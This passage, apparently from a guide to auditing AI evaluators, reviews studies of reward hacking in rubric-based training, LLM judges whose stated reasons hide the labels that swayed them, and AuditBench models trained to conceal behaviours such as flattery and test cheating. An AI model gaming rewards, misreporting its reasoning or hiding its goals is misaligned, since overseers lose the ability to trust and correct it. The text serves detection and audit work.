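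Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a shortcut when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The cause-for-concern figures support this less firmly than the paper implies, because 0.37 is only a weak resemblance by the paper's own rule. The defective network's maps did look different, but two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison.

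The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag. None of the methods could reliably show that a network depended on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

The user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. They tested SmoothGrad maps and two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly the output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". The other kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

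| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective model. Explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they may have raised some doubt. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it.

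The paper concludes that saliency maps can confirm a shortcut if it is visible and someone already suspects it. The auditor has to choose inputs that contain the suspected feature and make the map for the output that the feature is thought to favor. If the suspected feature is a tag on the X-ray, a map of an untagged X-ray or a map for a different diagnosis doesn't test whether the model relies on the tag.

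### Shortcuts that people can't see

Even a warned auditor would miss some shortcuts, because networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan by signs that clinicians generally can't identify. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR that doesn't require anyone to recognise a shortcut on a saliency map. It compares three networks: the one under audit, one that learns the same diagnosis from data in which sex no longer predicts it, and one that learns to predict sex. OSCAR divides every saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank across the test set.

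If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network by more than the diagnosis alone would explain. Suppose the two rankings have a correlation of 0.7, and their correlations with the balanced network's ranking are 0.5 and 0.4. The partial correlation, which removes what both share with the balanced network, is

(0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.4²)) = 0.63

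so most of the resemblance remains. In tests on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, Achara and colleagues found that their measures responded to how strongly the researchers had tied the attribute to the label in training. Dimming the regions that OSCAR identified also improved accuracy for the group that the network served worst.

This works well for invisible shortcuts but not for unknown ones, because someone has to suspect sex and label it first. Achara and colleagues cite earlier work that clustered saliency maps and found several recurring patterns nobody had specified in advance. That comes closer to finding unknown shortcuts, but a person still had to recognise what each pattern meant, which would be difficult if the pattern were a blur.

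OSCAR would be awkward to use on text because the third sentence of an answer could be about anything, whereas the top left corner of a chest X-ray shows roughly the same part of every patient. An auditor could instead rank functional parts, such as the opening, headings, citations and closing line. The method also suits a developer better than an outside auditor, because training the two comparison models takes data and money.

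### Looking inside a reward model

The gradient calculation also works on a reward model, with words in place of pixels. Bastings and others ran a similar planted-shortcut test on text classifiers and found that how well a method works depends on the task and the shortcut. An auditor therefore can't choose a method just because it performed best on someone else's data.

A reward model is in one way easier to take apart than an image network, because its last step is a simple sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that uses this. The model multiplies its final internal numbers h by a fixed set of weights w:

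r = w · h + b

Each layer adds its own contribution to h, so the score splits exactly into one part per component, which is that component's attribution. Nadaf compared these attributions with the effect of replacing one component's output on a preferred answer with its output on a rejected one and measuring how the score changed. If attribution were a good guide to cause, the components with the largest attributions would also have the largest effects.

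The two rankings did not match. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged −0.26 in one widely used reward model and −0.03 in another. In one example, the component with the largest attribution (5.60 points) was in the last layer, and replacing it had almost no effect on the score. Replacing the corresponding component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf explains that other components can make up for a late one, as the drain made up for the lung in the two-number image.

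The comparison covers only three pairs of answers per model. Swapping the first layer would also be expected to have a large effect, since everything afterwards depends on it. But the comparison is enough to show that an auditor shouldn't report an attribution as a cause. The correct test is slower, taking about 30 minutes per pair instead of 10 seconds.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the model's internal numbers that represent concepts such as agreement, verbosity and confidence. In the first reward model, pushing the numbers in any of those directions raised the score. But when Nadaf scored actual pairs of answers, the same model gave lower scores to the sycophantic, longer and more confident versions. The two results conflict, though neither is secure, because there were only two or three pairs per feature. An auditor who saw only the first result might conclude that the model rewards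 flattery and padding. Pushing toward hedging and pushing toward confidence both raised the score, even though the two are near opposites, which suggests that the directions may not represent the concepts they are named after.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can name. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build one into a reward model called SARM, which multiplies each active feature's strength by a weight and adds the results to get a score. In the larger version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any answer. An auditor can list the features that produced a score and exactly how much each one added.

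The weak point is the feature names, which GPT-4o wrote after reading text that activated each feature. It described one feature as technical and analytical content, such as calculations and programming. All three examples that Zhang and colleagues show for it are concluding statements, and two contain a final answer in a box. The feature could just as well detect that an answer has reached a conclusion.

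Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found this kind of mistake in their own results. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. A small subset of features separated the two groups cleanly and could easily have been mistaken for signs of good reasoning. The researchers also ran simpler classifiers on the same text. One that only counted words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out data. Another used only each solution's length, whether its reasoning section had an ending, and whether it had a boxed answer. It reached about 0.70, though with wide variation between test splits. Among the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.

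The features therefore largely tracked whether the solution was finished. Finishing is part of doing a task well, so this is not entirely a shortcut, but an auditor who accepted the label "good reasoning" would have missed what the features tracked. The autoencoder was applied to an ordinary language model, not a reward model, so the study shows how such features mislead people but not what any evaluator rewards. Before naming a feature, auditors should apply the study's remedy and check whether word counts and formatting predict the same thing, which is easy enough to do in every audit.

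Sparse autoencoders have worked better when the auditor already suspects a particular cue. Sun and colleagues suspected formatting, a visible cue, and confirmed that reward models relied on it by switching off the models' formatting features. Adebayo and colleagues recommend much the same approach for images.

### Judges' written reasons

Few auditors can inspect the internals of a commercial LLM judge, but almost any judge will generate an explanation of its verdict on request. Although easy to read, the explanation may not accurately describe the process that produced the verdict.

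Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this by adding false labels to pairs of answers. For each everyday factual question, they gave GPT-4o two answers, one labeled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it had the newer date, and in 42% when the researchers swapped the dates but left the answers unchanged. The written reasons from GPT-4o and the study's other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never mentioned the dates and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

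*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study that used six judges, 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. The labels gave the text's date or source (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The table shows the date results for five of the judges. "Shift" is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text under the two labelings. "Mentioned" is the share of the judge's reasons that referred to the date.

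| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mentioned | Stories: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The choices of the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted Qwen's choices on stories by 74 points, and 13% of its reasons mentioned education. Across all labels and judges, choices shifted by an average of 18 points on factual answers, where 10% of reasons mentioned the label, and 23 points on stories, where 2% did.

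Some of this preference is defensible, because a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date. A careful human judge might take the answer's age into account, but would say that they had done so.

A judge's mention of a cue is also unreliable evidence that the cue affected its choice. On the factual answers, 46% of Qwen's reasons and 25% of Gemma's referred to the author's ethnicity, yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved their choices by only 3 points and 0 points. An auditor who relied on the reasons would have attributed to both judges an ethnicity bias that the swap did not show, and would have missed GPT-4o's preference for recent dates.

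The prompt may partly explain these omissions. The judges had to give their choice first and then a brief reason. Because a language model writes its output in order, the reason could not have influenced the choice, and its short length left little room for secondary factors. Judges that reason at length before deciding might mention more. However, Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and others in which such models followed planted hints without acknowledging them. All six judges are from 2024 or 2025, and none of the texts were clinical, so an auditor should repeat the swap on the judge and answers being audited. This takes two runs per pair and no expert time.

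### Planting a shortcut to test the audit

An auditor can test an evaluator audit with the same method that exposed the limits of saliency maps. Before trusting a tool that found no shortcuts, the auditor can check whether it finds one that someone has deliberately planted.

1. A colleague who will not take part in the audit picks a feature that has no bearing on quality, such as a closing line that wishes the reader well.
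2. The colleague trains two reward models on the same preference pairs, but in one copy of the data adds the line to most of the preferred answers. For an LLM judge, a hidden instruction to favor the line can stand in for training, though it is a less realistic plant.
3. The colleague confirms the plant with a version of the spurious score. In pairs where neither answer has the line, the colleague adds it to the losing answer and counts how often the evaluator's choice reverses.
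4. The auditors receive several evaluators under code names, some with a plant and some without, and don't know how many of each there are.
5. Half the auditors get the tool and half get only the evaluators' scores, with the same time limit. All of them write down the shortcuts they suspect before anyone reveals the answers.

The colleague should also plant something diffuse, such as slightly shorter sentences throughout. A closing line is like a hospital tag on an image, and the blur was much harder to find than the tag. The evaluators without a planted shortcut are there to measure false alarms, but they may have shortcuts of their own, so an unexpected suspicion should be tested with an edited pair before anyone counts it as wrong.

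Human auditors are the main expense. If 8 of 10 auditors find the planted flaw with the tool and 3 of 10 find it without the tool, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

In a similar exercise with a language model, three of four blinded teams discovered that the model had a hidden reward-hacking objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *AuditBench*, where they replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained each of 56 chat models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong, and to avoid admitting it when asked. The agent investigated each model with a given set of tools and then made ten guesses about its behavior.

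The agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. This tool needed no access to the target's weights. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points for the models with the strongest training against confession.

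Sparse autoencoders illustrate why. They helped the agent discover that one model was biased against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but with each of two tools that don't need the model's weights, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to turn into the right hypothesis. The participants in the dog-breed study had a similar difficulty.

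AuditBench is more lenient than a real audit. Every model in it has something to find, and nine wrong guesses aren't penalized if the tenth is right, so it can't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a sound model. Its targets are also chat models, whereas an evaluator gives the auditor less to work with, often just a number. But an evaluator is easy to test in bulk because the auditor can change an answer and have it scored again.

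### What to do with an explanation

Explanations can help auditors identify features that an AI evaluator may be wrongly favoring. An auditor can read a few hundred of a judge's stated reasons in an afternoon and may find a preference that nobody had thought to test. If the auditor has a reward model's weights, an attribution map of its worst mistakes may also reveal such a preference. The auditor then needs to test each suspected preference with an edited pair, two versions of the same work that differ only in the relevant feature.

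An explanation can't prove that an evaluator ignores prestige. If a supplier offers sensible heatmaps, well-named features or thoughtful written reasons as proof, the auditor should ask for the results of swapping the names.

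## Testing while a policy is trained against the evaluator

A policy adapts to its evaluator during training, unlike patients, who do not adapt to an imaging classifier. An audit done before training covers only the kinds of answers that existed then, so its result may not hold for the answers the policy later learns to give.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers end with a sentence praising the answer's thoroughness, and the evaluator scores them slightly higher because of it. An audit of 200 answers would include about two of these, too few to notice. If each training step then raises the odds of such an ending by 5%, it appears in 10% of answers after 50 steps, 57% after 100 and 94% after 150.

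### Planting a preference and watching it grow

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of growth by deliberately adding a preference to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on instruction-following tasks and HealthBench questions. Each answer earned an ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They defined the start of hacking as the training step when the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

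The odds ratios in the table come from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
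| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the feature was more common in good answers, probably because training that reinforces good answers also reinforces the features that come with them. There are only three cases per task, but an auditor who has already counted how often each suspected shortcut occurs in good and bad answers can roughly guess which ones a policy will exploit first.

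In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose quickly once it began to grow, by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the run with the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when told to use it. The policy never exploited two other planted preferences, for blessings in the instruction tasks and for the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover, and that it might have found them with longer training. A training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator has no shortcuts.

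The harm also varied. Training without a planted preference raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the planted preference for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### The exploitation rate

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the evaluator's flaws, so an auditor needs a second evaluation of the same answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three models for this: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics as the training verifier but did not influence training.

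They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 scientific ones. In each domain, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. Most of the weak verifier's errors were in giving too much credit. It gave credit that the panel denied on 20% of the scientific criteria, and denied credit that the panel gave on 4%.

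Every 25 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 questions held out from training. They looked at the newly credited criteria, which are those that the verifier credited at this check but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. All three judges reject four of them, and two of the three reject one more. The exploitation rate is 40%, because a criterion counts only if all three judges reject it.

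| Domain | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel was rejecting about two-thirds of the improvements the verifier rewarded. The rejection rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the main policy's small size doesn't explain the increase.

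The rate can rise because the policy is gaining wrong credits faster or because it is gaining right ones more slowly. Suppose each interval at first brings 60 wrong new credits and 90 right ones, for a rate of 40%. If the right ones fall to 30 while the wrong ones stay at 60, the rate rises to 67%. An auditor should therefore report both counts alongside the rate.

In this case an outside test, HealthBench graded by GPT-4.1, confirms that something went wrong. When the medical policy trained with the weak verifier, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the score the weak verifier gave it kept rising. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score rose until step 350 and then held steady.

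The strong verifier's rates of 15% to 21% are harder to interpret because they may include some of the panel's own mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 separate verdicts. The strong verifier had an F1 score of 80.2 out of 100, and the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so by that measure the panel is no better at grading than the verifier it was checking. The weak verifier scored 76.3, which makes the panel's objections to it more credible.

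The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the split among the three causes was nearly the same for both. The classification isn't an independent check, because it relies on explanations written by GPT-5.4, a panel member. It still suggests a test to run before training, in which the verifier grades answers that satisfy only one half of a two-part criterion.

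### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To separate this problem from grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

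The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality, from 1 to 7 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three judges found the same pattern, but their prompt probably exaggerated it by telling them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The loss was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

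Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into presence-based and absence-based groups. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and an absence-based one by avoiding something, such as a false statement. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. Errors are harder to list in advance, as the planted wrong doses showed.

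During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, which added about 13 points (0.902 × 14.9) to the rubric score. The untrained model met 51.6% of the absence-based criteria. If the trained policy had failed all of them, it would have lost only about 4 points (0.086 × 51.6), and its score would still have risen by 9 points.

Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false barely changed, so the additional errors apparently came from the policy making more claims rather than less accurate ones. A patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more errors.

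These results are correlations, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a causal test. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage, the score on the usual criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria held out from training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes this decline to adding up points rather than to the criteria themselves. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

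They then changed one thing at a time and retrained.

| Change to the reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Triple weight for critical criteria, less for trivial ones | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. So adding up points causes part of the loss. Most of the loss remains after grouping, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also apply.

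### Different results in medicine, science and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the training in three other domains. To compare the domains, the researchers used four general criteria: a good answer deals with the main request first, suits the person asking, leaves out padding, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared answers from before and after training without a rubric. The percentages exclude ties and cases where reversing the order of the answers changed a judge's choice.

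| Domain | Untrained score | Change after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

The two judges disagree almost completely on science. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to completeness than to brevity. Yet when DeepSeek judged padding separately, almost none of the trained answers it had preferred passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained ones. An auditor using only one of these judges would have reported either a great success or a failure, depending on the judge. Scientists would have to say which answers are more useful to them.

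Testing the reward on edited pairs before training can predict what a policy will learn to add, but not whether the additions will do harm. In medicine, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. In science, naming an extra item did not raise the reward. In writing, adding relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the reward by 18.9 points, yet the writing improved with training.

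In *Rubric Dropout*, the training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to outside questions every 20 steps. In medicine, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. It fell further in science, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. The reward on the training questions did not reveal these declines. Over steps 400 to 600, it averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science.

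The reversal has several possible causes. The science rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* had about 27 criteria per question, compared with 7.5 in the other study, and training lasted twice as long. Late in training, every science answer also reached the length limit, so truncated answers may account for part of the drop. Whatever the cause, an auditor shouldn't assume that science is safer than medicine.

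The studies also differ on timing. The outside scores in *Rubric Dropout* and in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs rose for about 200 steps or more before any decline. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so a first check at step 100 would have come after most of the drop.

### When the panel shares the verifier's blind spots

The exploitation rate counts only the errors the panel detects. If a policy exploits a flaw that the verifier shares with even one panel judge, the credit it wrongly receives isn't counted, and the rate could fall while the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out shared failures. Their judges came from three model families, but one of them, GPT-5.4, has the same developer as both verifiers.

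A simple formula estimates how much independent evidence a panel provides. With k judges, and an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

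Newer judges also tend to make the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as often (0.42) as Gemini models did with one another (0.40).

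A judge from a different family than the training verifier is still useful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured a 28.1-point loss of appropriateness with such a judge, but only an 8.2-point loss with a judge from the verifier's own family.

Small open models may also help, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Although a mixed panel of 11 judges had 3.8 effective votes, it chose the right answer less often than the three leading models did (91.5% compared with 93.3%). An auditor could therefore use the leading models for the score and a small model's disagreements with them to pick cases for experts.

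Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with experts used answers from GPT-4 models. Answers that a policy has adapted to a verifier may be harder to grade, so the comparison doesn't establish how far to trust the panel. The only direct remedy is for experts to check some of the criteria that the verifier and the whole panel credited, because errors they all missed would be among those criteria, not the disputed ones.

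### What to measure at each check

Before training, the auditor should set aside about 300 questions, together with some expert-written criteria that training will never use. Grading the untrained model's answers twice shows how much the scores vary by chance. A check at steps 10, 25 and 50, and every 25 steps after that, would catch both the early and the late declines. Each check has six parts:

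1. Score the current answers with the verifier and with a panel, using the full rubric.
2. Calculate the exploitation rate and count the right and wrong new credits.
3. Score the answers on the held-out expert criteria.
4. Have at least two judges compare the answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric and in both orders.
5. Record the average length and how many answers contain each suspected shortcut.
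6. Plant clinical errors in a few dozen current answers and see whether the verifier and the panel notice them.

The certainty of the results depends on the number of questions, not the number of votes, so three judges' verdicts on 300 answers count as 300 observations. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a spurious significant difference in up to 28% of some comparisons.

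Someone should also read early and late answers side by side, because a new pattern may look harmless in any single answer. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that does this from the training logs. It was given only the questions, answers, scores and rubrics, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each training step separately missed the hacking in three of six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

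### When to stop

*Rubric Dropout* recommends watching for divergence, meaning that the panel's independent score falls while the verifier's score rises. Divergence is a better reason to stop training than a large gap between the two scores, because a verifier that is always generous produces a large gap from the beginning. A constant bias in either judge can't cause divergence, but a bias that depends on the answers can. For example, a panel that dislikes long answers will give lower scores as the answers grow, even if they are getting better.

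The scores from Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-verifier runs can be used to test a stopping rule. Under this rule, a check sets a record if the panel's score is at least one point above the previous record. Training stops after two checks in a row without a record, and the developer returns to the policy saved at the last record.

| Step | Panel, medicine | HealthBench | Panel, science |
|---|---|---|---|
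| 0 | 24.6% | 21.4% | 30.2% |
| 50 | 29.9% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 25.5% | 33.0% |
| 150 | 35.8% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 36.5% | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| 250 | 37.9% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| 300 | 36.9% | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| 350 | 37.9% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| 400 | 36.5% | 28.0% | 34.7% |
| 450 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 35.3% |

In medicine, the rule stops training at step 350 and returns to step 250, where the HealthBench score was 29.1%, compared with 27.7% at the end of training. In science, it stops at step 300 and returns to step 200, where the panel score was within half a point of its best. If checks happen every 25 steps, the rule should wait for four checks instead of two. The rule fits these two runs partly because it was based on them, so a developer should try it on an earlier run before relying on it.

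Going back to an earlier policy can work almost as well as changing the training. *Rubric Dropout* slowed the decline by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step. But in medicine, the best score was 31.5% with half the criteria left out, compared with 31.2% at the peak of the ordinary run.

A developer who can't afford a panel at every check has a cheaper signal, which Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how probable each word was with and without the rubric:

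gap = average of [log p(word | question) − log p(word | question and rubric)]

If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, that word contributes log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, to the gap. As the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric, the gap approaches zero. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak verifier's score was still rising at or near the end of training. The calculation requires the policy's word probabilities, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

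Neither the panel's rubric score nor this gap measures what the rubric omits. With the strong verifier in medicine, both kept improving until the end of training, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Training should therefore also stop if scores on the held-out expert criteria keep falling, or if judges without the rubric consistently prefer the untrained model.

### When to call in experts

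Experts can't grade the answers at every check. At 15 minutes per answer, having two physicians each compare 100 pairs at each of 19 checks would take 1,900 hours of physician time.

It makes sense to call in experts when the judges without a rubric disagree with each other, as they did on science, or with the rubric score. It also makes sense when both the verifier and the panel miss a planted error, or when a new habit spreads through the answers while every score rises. Before anyone uses the final policy, experts should also compare it with the untrained model, even if no check found a problem.

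If blinded physicians prefer the trained policy's answer in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the preference rate is 50% to 69%, which is barely evidence of an improvement. The physicians should also check about 100 criteria that the verifier and every panel judge credited. If they accept all 100, up to about 3% of such credits could still be wrong. If they reject ten, the panel has missed something that the policy may already be exploiting, and the panel's earlier scores are no longer a good enough reason to continue training.

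## Repairing a shortcut and checking the repair

Once an auditor has confirmed a shortcut, there are five main options.

| Option | Example | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the data and retrain | Repeat the training pairs in which the shorter answer is better | The training data |
| Remove the feature from the input | Delete author names before scoring | A feature that can go without changing the content |
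| Alter the model | Switch off internal features that respond to headings | The weights |
| Narrow the use | Compare only answers of similar length | Users who keep to the limit |
| Withdraw the evaluator | Return to expert grading | Expert time |

An auditor of a commercial LLM judge can't retrain it or change its internals, so the remaining options are to clean the input, narrow the judge's use or withdraw it. Cleaning the input can easily remove names but not an answer's length.

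### Repairs in medical imaging

Müller and Berens compared nine repairs on a network that detects fluid around the lung. They chose its training X-rays so that in 95% of them, patients with fluid were of one sex and patients without it were of the other. They then tested each network on X-rays with the opposite pattern, where a network that relies on sex does badly.

The simplest repair was to rebalance the data. Of 1,000 such X-rays, 950 follow the pattern and 50 are exceptions. Drawing each exception about 19 times as often as each of the others makes the two groups equal in size, so sex no longer predicts the diagnosis.

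Disentanglement changes the network instead. It splits the numbers that the network computes for each image into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting sex, and penalises any dependence between them:

loss = prediction error + λ × dependence between the two parts

The second term can use distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as its measure. Adversarial training uses no split. It trains a second classifier to predict sex from the network's internal numbers, and trains the network to make that classifier fail.

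| Repair | AUC, original test | AUC, opposite pattern | Sex predicted from the disease part | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |
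| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 min |

Rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement in AUC, and distance correlation alone barely helped. MMD made results worse on the original test, perhaps because it compares only the overall distributions of the two parts. It would be zero for two identical parts, even though each could be predicted exactly from the other.

The fourth column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part meant for the disease, where 50% is guessing. After rebalancing, it still identified the sex in 67% of cases. The model may not use a feature that a classifier can detect, but the results on eye scans suggest some caution. There the confounder was artificial image noise. After rebalancing, the noise could be detected in 80% of cases, and the AUC on the opposite pattern was 0.90. When the researchers added distance correlation,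 detection fell to 55% and the AUC rose to 0.98.

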